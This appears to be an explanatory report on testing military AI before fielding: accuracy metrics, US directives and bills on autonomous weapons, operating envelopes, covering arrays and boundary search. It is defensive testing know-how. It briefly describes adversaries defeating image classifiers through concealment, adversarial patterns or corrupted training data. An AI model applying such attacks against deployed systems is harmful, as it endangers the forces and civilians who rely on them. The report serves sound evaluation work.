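# Testing military AI before fielding: operating limits, unfamiliar inputs, fallback modes and safe shutdown

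## What military testing examines and why average accuracy is not enough

Armed forces use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to decide whether a system is fit to field. They gather evidence about the system and judge whether it meets its specification and serves its purpose. Aircraft, missiles and radios have gone through TEVV for decades, and systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) go through it too. One assumption behind the older methods is that a system will behave between two tested conditions much as it did at each of them, but this often fails for systems that contain AI.

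Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle patrols a road and uses a camera and an image classifier to recognise enemy tanks. Testing it means putting it in chosen conditions and recording what happens. Range staff park tanks, trucks and buses at known places, send the vehicle past, and log each label the classifier gives beside the object's true identity. Evaluation means judging those results, including whether finding nine tanks out of ten is good enough, why the vehicle missed the tenth, and what the designers should fix. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation as assessing whether it meets the sponsor's operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable". If the specification requires the vehicle to recognise a tank at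 one kilometre in daylight, a good series of runs on a sunny range can verify that. The same vehicle can still fail validation, because the unit that receives it may meet tanks at dusk, under netting and behind smoke.

When part of the system has learned its behaviour from examples, testers have to verify and validate the examples as well. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for US government test teams, distinguishes verifying data from validating it. To verify data, testers check that the images are correct, correctly labelled, sufficient in number and free of deliberate corruption. To validate data, they check that the images cover the intended mission. A large and faultless set of desert photographs would pass verification but fail validation if the vehicle is going to a northern forest.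 Testers also verify that the model performs its task on images the developers kept out of training, then validate that this performance is adequate for where and how a unit will use it. Accreditation, the official decision that data or a model are acceptable for a specific use, is a separate step that someone other than the testers may take.

### AI and autonomy

People often use "autonomy" and "AI" interchangeably, which causes trouble for testers. Autonomy means that a machine performs a delegated task without external control. AI is one means of performing the task. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook illustrates the difference with a ground vehicle that carries cargo. One component might use machine learning to interpret the camera video. The route planner might use an older kind of AI, a set of complex rules written by programmers. Another component might combine the outputs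 of both and decide when to brake or steer. An autonomous vehicle could also operate without any machine learning. A classifier that only draws a box around a possible tank on a gunner's screen, on the other hand, is AI with very little autonomy.

Testers can measure the classifier alone, on stored images, to learn how often its labels are right, but a high score does not show that the vehicle will accomplish its mission. That also depends on how quickly the label reaches the brakes or the operator, what the other components do with a wrong label, and how the operator reacts. The guidebook compares this with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then again in the flying aircraft.

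### Developmental and operational test

Armed forces divide testing by purpose. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when representative users operate it under realistic conditions and threats. For the patrol vehicle, developmental testing would include running the classifier on stored images and driving prototypes round a range. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers would take the vehicle on a mission while another unit played the enemy and tried to hide from it.

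In the United States, both contractors and the government conduct developmental tests, but only the government conducts operational tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, describes how responsibilities are divided. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which plan and run most of the trials. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how lethal it is.

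The second of those two offices is now much smaller. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff and drop any function that the law did not require. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in that month, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach users with undocumented shortfalls. Their claim about shortfalls is a forecast, and their own office was cut, but they also read the test plans.

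The division between developmental and operational testing has suited AI badly. The Air Force traditionally treated the two as phases that did not overlap. An aircraft that failed operational test went back to developmental test, and one that passed went to the squadrons. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this history (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee wrote that the process had served most weapon systems well for some 70 years, but that it was not designed for AI software and failed when applied to it. Developers retrain a model whenever conditions shift, and someone must then evaluate the retrained model under both the old conditions and the new ones. The committee found in 2023 that the department had no standard and repeatable process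 for integrating, acquiring or sustaining AI. The few cases the committee knew of, such as the image-analysis effort Project Maven, were additions to programmes already in service.

That finding is out of date in one respect, because the Pentagon published both of its guidebooks on the subject in 2025. However, projects have not always followed the department's guidance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October 2026 report by the congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition, which is the vehicle's job in the example.

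### Why learned software is hard to test

Ordinary software is hard to test, but programmers write its rules and other programmers can read them. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the training process adjusts numerical values, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally don't correspond in any simple way to tanks, trucks or roads. An inspector therefore cannot find out what the model treats as a tank by reading its code.

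A model can give right answers for a bad reason. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a vehicle whose vision component triggers a stop whenever a certain shade of red appears, whatever the shape. On a test course where every red object is a stop sign, the component would score perfectly. A tester would find the fault only by thinking to put some other red object beside the road, and testers have no list of such shortcuts to work from.

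Testers of physical systems can usually assume that performance changes smoothly as conditions change. They measure an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and interpolate between the points, using an established body of statistical theory called design of experiments. Where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, they can use physics to predict where to look. No theory makes such predictions possible for most machine-learning models. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that small changes in input can cause large changes in output, and that regions of bad performance may be scattered through the middle of the conditions of use as well as at the edges. Interpolation then makes the model look more predictable than it is. The same sensitivity makes failures difficult to reproduce, since no range crew can recreate a scene exactly, pixel for pixel.

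Testers also cannot test every situation. Weather, terrain, light, bystanders, friendly units and enemy action can combine into billions to trillions of possible situations, according to the autonomy guidebook. For example, thirty conditions with only two settings each make 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, and forty make about 1.1 trillion.

An enemy can deliberately change the conditions a model faces, while a delivery company can at least expect next month's streets to resemble last month's. An opponent who learns that a classifier fails on tanks under a particular netting will use more of that netting. He may also paint patterns that defeat the model but would not confuse a human observer, or corrupt the training data before the model is built. Realistic images of his newest equipment in combat are also scarce. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed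 models would meet conditions absent from their training data. Testers choose how often each condition appears in a test set, and the mix in combat may be different, so a model's average accuracy in testing may not hold in the field.

### What an average hides

Suppose that testers try the vehicle's classifier on 10,000 images, of which 500 show the scene through dust.

| Condition | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
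|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| Dusty | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,510 | 95.1% |

A summary slide would probably show the last figure, which is correct for a mission in which one image in twenty is dusty. That share changes with the weather and the number of vehicles ahead on a dirt road. If *d* is the share of dusty images, and accuracy within each condition stays as measured, the expected accuracy is 0.98 × (1 − *d*) + 0.40 × *d*, or 0.98 − 0.58*d*. With half the mission in dust, it is 69%. If a unit needs 90%, the classifier falls short once about 14% of the images are dusty.

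Relying on the average also leads developers to work on the wrong improvements. Because clear images make up 95% of the set, raising accuracy on them by one point, from 98% to 99%, adds as much to the overall score as raising accuracy on dusty images by nineteen points, from 40% to 59%. A contractor whose bonus depends on the overall score would have little reason to improve accuracy on dusty images.

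Reporting each condition separately fixes this problem, at least for the conditions that testers thought to separate, but it does not show which errors the classifier makes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images contain a tank. If all 490 errors are missed tanks, the vehicle finds only 51% of the tanks. If all 490 are false alarms, it finds every tank, but a third of the objects it labels as tanks (490 of 1,490) are something else. Both classifiers have an accuracy of 95.1%. The second may be preferable for a scout that reports to a human analyst, but it could be unacceptable on an armed vehicle. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical agent detector. If developers reward only successful detection during training, the detector will tend to give more false alarms, possibly so many that troops can no longer use it. How many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed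 attack is a question for commanders, and developers cannot settle it alone.

Errors that occur together are a further problem, because the next image may not correct a mistake. If errors were independent, an error rate of 4.9% would give five errors in a row a probability of 0.049⁵, or about one in 3.5 million. At the 60% error rate in the dust, the same calculation gives 0.6⁵, or about one in 13. The actual probability is higher, because successive images of one tank through one cloud are nearly the same, so an error on the first makes an error on the second more likely. Ten vehicles with identical software in the same cloud may also all fail at once, so a commander could not rely on one to cover for another.

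All 10,000 images also came from a working camera. Accuracy on these stored images, however high, is no evidence of what the vehicle does when mud covers the lens, when the video freezes on an old frame, or when the radio fails just as the operator wants to call off an attack, because that depends on the whole vehicle. US policy requires that forces be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so the AI guidebook tells testers to assess the means of doing this.

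None of this makes the average useless. It lets developers compare two versions of a model on the same images, and a model with a poor average can go back to the workshop without further expense. The advice of the Department of Defense is to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods: planned statistical samples for the average, and for the worst case a deliberate hunt in which each result guides the choice of the next trial. The hunt has a weakness of its own, since finding a failure does not reveal how often it will happen in use. A fielding decision needs both kinds of evidence, and for a vehicle like the one in the example it needs them on four questions:

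1. In which conditions and for which tasks have testers shown that the vehicle performs, and where does that performance break down?
2. What does it do with an input unlike anything in its training data?
3. How does it behave after losing a sensor, its navigation signal or contact with its operator?
4. Can people stop it at any moment, and is it safe once it has stopped?

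## What the rules require before fielding

The main US rule on these questions for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The second version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from guided munitions to armed vehicles, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed machines. The directive therefore does not cover the patrol vehicle in the example while it only looks for tanks, but does once the Army adds a gun and uses the classifier to find targets.

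Whether the armed vehicle would count as autonomous depends on who picks the target. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has picked. The operator may pick a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but naming a type of target does not count as picking one, so a vehicle sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous even though a person chose the model.

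### What the tests have to show

Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. Testing on a range where the tanks stand in the same places every day would not give that confidence. The unit playing the enemy needs the freedom to watch the vehicle, learn what fools it and try again.

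The directive contains no pass mark, so two programmes with very different error rates could both comply. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the department defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean getting the lowest possible risk by never firing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. There is a case for letting the standard vary, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a munition that circles over a town should not have to meet the same number. But it also means that people who want a weapon set the real standard for it in its test plan.

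The rule on limits requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Testers can check this directly, for example by giving the vehicle a boundary and a deadline, then placing a target it can reach only by breaking one of them.

The current rules are weak on lost communications. The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, after losing contact, they would not engage targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version has no such rule, and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. The practical effect may be small, because a drone built to choose its own targets when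 the enemy jams its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs approval from senior officials unless another exemption applies. But the old rule was easy to test, since testers could cut the link and check whether the weapon engaged a target that no operator had selected.

A gap remains in the 2023 text, which does not expressly forbid an operator-supervised autonomous weapon from continuing to fire after it loses its link to the operator. By the department's definition, the operator of such a weapon must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and a broken link takes that ability away. But the duty to stop or ask for input applies only when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, so it could go on firing while it is still within its time and area limits.

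### Testing again after a change

After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must be tested appropriately to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive bases this testing on operating states, which describe what the system is doing at a given moment. The patrol vehicle might have states for searching, tracking, firing and returning to base. A table called the state transition matrix records which state can follow which. A new or revised state requires additional tests, and a change to the matrix may require repeating operational testing for the whole system.

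This suits conventional software better than machine learning. If engineers retrain the classifier on new images, the vehicle still searches, tracks, fires and returns in the same order, but it may track and fire at different things. The list of states may stay the same. The general duty to test changes still applies, but it concerns critical safety features, so it covers the retraining only if someone decides that the ability to tell a tank from a bus is one of them, as any sensible tester would.

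The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogramme the weapon's algorithms on new input data. Quick reprogramming helps a force correct a fault or keep up with a changing enemy, but it also creates more changes to retest.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. They must verify these main points:

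| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have confirmed this with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Failures | The design limits their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
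| Tests | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct faults |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised weapons that fire at objects, not people, to defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack. A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, are also exempt when used against equipment. All of these weapons must still be tested.

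An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". If engineers retrain a model every few weeks, each update might look minor even though the model comes to differ greatly from the one the officials saw.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing, so the weapon must still undergo realistic tests, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were done. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous weapon waivers among the notable AI measures in the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

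Commentators disagree more about the 2023 directive's worth than about its content. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that it clarified the policy without substantially changing it. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and for that reason called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's testing requirements support both views. They are serious, but they depend on words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable", which officials interpret case by case.

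### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out more detailed duties for programme managers and the services' test organisations. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers all AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires, so it applies to the unarmed patrol vehicle too.

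The rules require a plan for managing data, which includes keeping one test dataset away from the developers. They also require planning for the fact that training the same model twice on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Testing must keep pace with the developers' updates and continue after the system enters service.

Under the manual, operational testing of the model alone "may include" one list of activities, but testing of the model inside the complete system "must include" another. The compulsory list covers how the model interacts with other components and with people, what happens when it makes an error, and any unplanned behaviour that emerges. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a vehicle's small computer, since the compressed version may perform worse than the one they measured in the laboratory. To assess how the system works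 with people, testers record how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. This emphasis on the complete system is right for an operational test because units in the field never use the model alone.

The manual's largest limitation is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the department considers this the most mature area for such testing. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward; generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots; and "other advanced types of AI". The department committed to updating the manual when test procedures for these matured. Unless a later edition covers them, the manual omits much of what armed forces have since wanted to buy.

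The directive still requires rigorous and realistic tests for an excluded system, such as a drone that learned to manoeuvre and attack through reinforcement learning. But the test team would have to work out for itself which tests to run, and under pressure to finish, it could test too little without breaking any rule in the manual.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation must approve departures from the manual for programmes on the office's oversight list. That list has shrunk, so fewer programmes now need this approval.

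### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly intended to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. No new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is still the one to follow.

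The order gives few clues about how the testing rules might change. The update must account for rapidly evolving AI, respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to use "rigorous" measures, including TEVV, to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Most of these are standard computer security concerns. The same passage requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system they depend on without the government's approval.

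Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The choice affects testers because the definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems go to senior review. A narrower definition would reduce the number of reviews even if the testing requirements stayed the same.

The memorandum also calls for standard TEVV methods for AI in national security. The Secretary, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them to two White House officials. The methods may be classified and are to be published only "where appropriate". Routing the work through the National Security Agency, which protects government networks, again suggests a concern with security. This part of the memorandum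 gives the operational test office no role. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum's definitions may be its most useful part for testers. It defines robustness as a system's ability to keep performing as circumstances vary, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the 2023 directive, which requires that AI be robust "according to design requirements". If the requirements for the patrol vehicle mention only dry weather, it could meet the directive's wording without being tested in rain. Under the memorandum's definition, someone should test it in rain too. The definition sets no standard for how well the vehicle must perform there, and it might be reasonable to require only that it stop safely.

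The same list defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A stop button alone would not be enough, because the operator also has to see that something has gone wrong. But the definition includes no time limit. A vehicle that takes thirty seconds to obey a command would meet it, even if the vehicle was already aiming at a bus when the command was sent.

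The memorandum directs federal agencies, but nobody can sue to enforce it. A later president could cancel it, just as it replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject, and a Secretary of Defense can rewrite the directive. This is the main reason some members of Congress want to put testing requirements into law.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the strictest of the proposals, S. 4697, on 8 June 2026. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would require a weapon that could not complete an engagement within its limits to stop until a human operator and a commander had evaluated the situation. The directive requires only that the weapon stop or obtain an operator's input. The bill would also bring back the rule on lost communications and extend it from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons, so that an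 uncrewed weapon that lost contact could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

Schiff's bill would also require the weapon to show its operators the quality of its data inputs in real or near-real time. In the dust example, the vehicle would have to show that its camera images were no longer clear enough. The directive calls for clear feedback on the system's status but does not mention the quality of its inputs. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it.

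The committee took its own text mainly from another bill of the same date, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and put it into its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. As described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an engagement. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the senior review into law, along with criteria for TEVV.

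The committee's draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could improve testing more than some of the stricter-sounding provisions, because near misses in service can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. Under the draft, the operational test office must ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. As Liang pointed out, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

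The House Armed Services Committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion. Section 1513, among the provisions on cyber and AI, instructed the department to update its own policy, taking many of the same issues into account. The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not settled everything. Neither version was law at that date. In the House's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the title on research and testing includes sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, regional test hubs, an alternative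 test pathway for designated programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. That title has no general section on autonomous weapons, though the House had placed its earlier provision under a different title.

### Allied and international rules

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including software unrelated to weapons. Its first part is a directive that ministry staff must follow, although, like the Pentagon's, it is internal policy and not a statute. Project teams have to assess ethical risks as well as safety, and verify and validate the system throughout its life. British safety practice also relies on an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. While an American test report is mainly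 a record of what the system did, an assurance case must include the reasons those results justify using the system in a stated place for a stated purpose, which makes gaps in the evidence easier to see.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under the reliability principle, each application should have well-defined uses, with testing and assurance for those uses throughout its life. Another principle, governability, includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. NATO's principles are political commitments, and each member decides through its national procedures what evidence is enough.

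Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions legally requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. When such a state studies, develops or acquires one, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews as a matter of policy.

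Article 36 specifies no test, error rate or method, so the evidence needed depends on the legal question. A lawyer cannot judge whether soldiers can aim a weapon only at military targets without knowing how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, and in what conditions. An average error rate measured on a clear day would not show how often this happens in a town full of smoke. Retraining makes the review duty harder to apply, because states have not agreed on how much a model must change before it becomes a new weapon that needs another review.

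Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their experts have worked from a draft called the rolling text. Versions of it would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and control the rest, for example by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a stronger text. The draft binds no state, and even if the parties adopted it as a protocol, it would bind only the states that joined.

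## Setting the limits of operation and searching for where they fail

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the limits its commander intended, but a commander can set sensible limits only if testers have found where the weapon works. Testers record these findings as an operating envelope, the set of conditions and tasks for which they have shown a system's performance and officials have approved its use. Pilots have long worked with envelopes of speed, altitude and load. The patrol vehicle's envelope needs many more factors because it must also describe what the camera can see.

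### Writing the envelope

The test team starts by listing the factors that could affect how well the vehicle does its job. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense groups these factors under weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces. Weather alone includes sun angle, humidity, wind and visibility, so the team has to choose a workable level of detail. A single choice between "good weather" and "bad weather" would lump rain together with dust, though they affect a camera differently, but thirty separate weather measurements would make the test plan unmanageable.

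Suppose the team settles on ten factors, with three settings each:

| Factor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert road | Farmland | Town |
| Weather | Clear | Rain | Dust |
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night |
| Vehicle speed | 10 km/h | 25 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance to target | 300 m | 600 m | 1,000 m |
| Target type | Older tank | Modern tank | Tank with added armour |
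| Concealment | None | Branches | Netting |
| Jamming | None | Intermittent | Continuous |
| Friendly vehicles nearby | None | A few | Many |
| Civilians nearby | None | A few | Many |

These settings are only test points. The envelope itself needs ranges in units that somebody can measure during a mission, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing when the vehicle has crossed it. "No heavy dust" is little help to an operator because people disagree about what counts as heavy. "Visibility of at least 2 km" is better, provided that the vehicle or its crew can measure visibility.

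A range for each factor is still not enough, because factors interact. A camera needs longer exposures in low light, and movement blurs long exposures. The vehicle might recognise tanks at 40 km/h by day and at 10 km/h at dusk, yet fail at 40 km/h at dusk. The team therefore divides the conditions into regions and attaches a performance requirement to each. With invented figures, part of the result might look like this:

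| Region | Conditions | Requirement | Approved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Day, visibility of at least 2 km, speed up to 40 km/h | Finds 95% of tanks within 1,000 m; labels at most 1% of other vehicles as tanks | Reports go straight to the unit |
| Restricted | Day or dusk, visibility of at least 1 km, speed up to 15 km/h | Finds 85% of tanks within 600 m; labels at most 3% of other vehicles as tanks | An analyst checks every report |
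| Outside | All other conditions | Warns the operator within five seconds and stops labelling objects | Driving only |

The requirement in the last row gives testers something to check outside the envelope. It would also have settled how to handle the classifier that was right on only 40% of dusty images, by letting the unit drive the vehicle in thick dust but not use it to look for tanks.

Testers should also keep separate records of the conditions in which the vehicle failed and those that nobody tried, since units often use equipment in ways its designers did not plan. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings, which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous vehicle may have no crew to make such an adjustment, so testers have to establish whether it can do the new job. A commander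 who wants to take the patrol vehicle into snow needs to know whether it has failed in snow or has never been tested there. If it has never been tested, a short series of tests might be enough to extend the envelope.

### Covering the combinations

Ten factors with three settings each make 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations. If a live run takes 20 minutes, including moving the tanks and resetting the range, a crew working ten hours a day would need more than five years to try each combination once.

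Engineers can reduce this with a covering array, a test plan that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, but not every combination of all ten. With four of the factors, for example, nine runs are enough instead of 81:

| Run | Light | Weather | Speed | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | 10 km/h | None |
| 2 | Day | Rain | 25 km/h | Branches |
| 3 | Day | Dust | 40 km/h | Netting |
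| 4 | Dusk | Clear | 25 km/h | Netting |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | 40 km/h | None |
| 6 | Dusk | Dust | 10 km/h | Branches |
| 7 | Night | Clear | 40 km/h | Branches |
| 8 | Night | Rain | 10 km/h | Netting |
| 9 | Night | Dust | 25 km/h | None |

Any two columns together contain all nine pairs of settings. If the classifier always fails when dusk and high speed are combined, it will fail in run 5.

The minimum for all ten factors is 14 runs, which would take less than five hours at 20 minutes each. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) used an exhaustive computer search to show that no plan with 13 runs exists. For 11 to 20 factors, 15 runs are enough. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes tables of ready-made plans, so test teams don't need to construct their own.

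Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three settings combine. The nine-run plan includes dusk with dust (run 6), dusk with netting (run 4) and dust with netting (run 3), but never all three at once, so a classifier that fails only on a netted tank in dust at dusk would pass every run. The 14-run plan has the same weakness. Each run contains 120 combinations of three settings, so 14 runs test at most 1,680 of the 3,240 possible combinations and leave at least 48% untested.

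Covering larger combinations costs more. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, published the best limits known at the time for combinations of three and four:

| Coverage for ten three-setting factors | Combinations to include | Fewest runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 405 | 14 |
| Every set of three | 3,240 | Between 39 and 45 |
| Every set of four | 17,010 | Between 117 and 159 |
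| Every set of ten | 59,049 | 59,049 |

Whether pairs are enough depends on what causes failures. JMP, a maker of statistical software, says in its manual that most failures come from interactions among a small number of components. That is a reasonable guide for a radio or an engine controller, but a weaker one for a learned classifier, which may react to something outside the ten factors, as in the stop-sign example, or fail at a speed between two that were tested.

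Failures can also depend on chance. The manual counts a combination as detected if every test containing it fails, but classifiers seldom fail so consistently. If this classifier fails half the time at dusk and high speed, and the plan includes that pair only once, the team has an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would have to repeat runs, and detecting a lower failure rate would take more of them.

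Even so, 14 well-chosen runs are a much better start than 14 runs on the sunny road nearest the workshop. They tend to expose crude faults with little effort, and the team can use simulation to run larger plans that cover every set of three or four.

### Searching for the edge

A covering array fixes every run in advance. Boundary search uses each result to choose the next run, so that most of the effort goes into conditions where the vehicle is close to failing. Suppose the team wants to know how far visibility can fall before the vehicle no longer recognises a tank at 600 m. With one factor, the search could go like this:

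1. Testers simulate both ends of the range. With visibility of 3,000 m, the vehicle recognises the tank at 1,100 m. With visibility of 200 m, it does so only at 150 m.
2. They score each run by its margin, which is the recognition distance minus the required 600 m. The scores are +500 and −450. A plain pass or fail would conceal how close each run came.
3. They choose the next run halfway between a pass and a failure. At 1,600 m visibility the margin is +300, so the edge must be lower. Runs at 900, 550 and 725 m give margins of +40, −180 and −70.
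4. They stop when they have located the edge closely enough. After six runs, it is somewhere between 725 and 900 m. Evenly spaced runs would have needed 17 to locate it as closely.
5. They confirm the result live, by sending the real vehicle past a real tank at visibilities around those values.

In this example, the envelope's lower limit of 1 km would leave a little room for error.

Halving the interval works only if there is a single edge, because the search will miss any pocket of failures elsewhere. It also searches only one factor, and there are ten. Testers therefore fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that almost instantly predicts the vehicle's margin from the runs so far. They use it to pick conditions likely to reveal failures, but still do some runs in areas they have not explored.

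The Department of Defense recommends combining two automated methods. Boundary search looks for places where the output changes rapidly. Outlier search looks for individual results far from the expected pattern, for example by counting how many standard deviations a result is from the average. If similar runs give an average recognition distance of 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 50 m, a run at 750 m is five standard deviations low. It still meets the 600 m requirement, but something unusual happened, and a slightly different scene might produce a failure. Both methods help testers decide which conditions to test in live trials, but they depend on a simulation that represents the real system well enough.

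The guidebook places these searches in a repeating cycle. Testers first run cheap experiments in large batches, discard conditions where the system obviously succeeds or fails, and examine the rest in slower, more realistic tests. When the two sets of results disagree, the model behind the cheap experiments is usually flawed, so the team repairs it and runs the batch again. Recording the vehicle's internal data during live trials can also help the team learn whether it missed a tank because of the camera, the classifier or the training data.

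### Failures that develop over time

Some failures depend on the order and timing of events. A vehicle might cope with a cloud of dust and with a truck crossing the road, but not with a truck that appears two seconds after the dust. Every extra second multiplies the number of possible sequences, and most of them reveal nothing useful.

Adaptive stress testing is one way to search a system's operating limits for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X has no image classifier, but the method doesn't require knowledge of how the tested system works. The team had only a sealed software file from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

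The simulator moves forward one second at a time. At each step, a search program picks a disturbance, which in this study was how the pilots flew when they were not following a warning. At the end of the run, the program receives a score:

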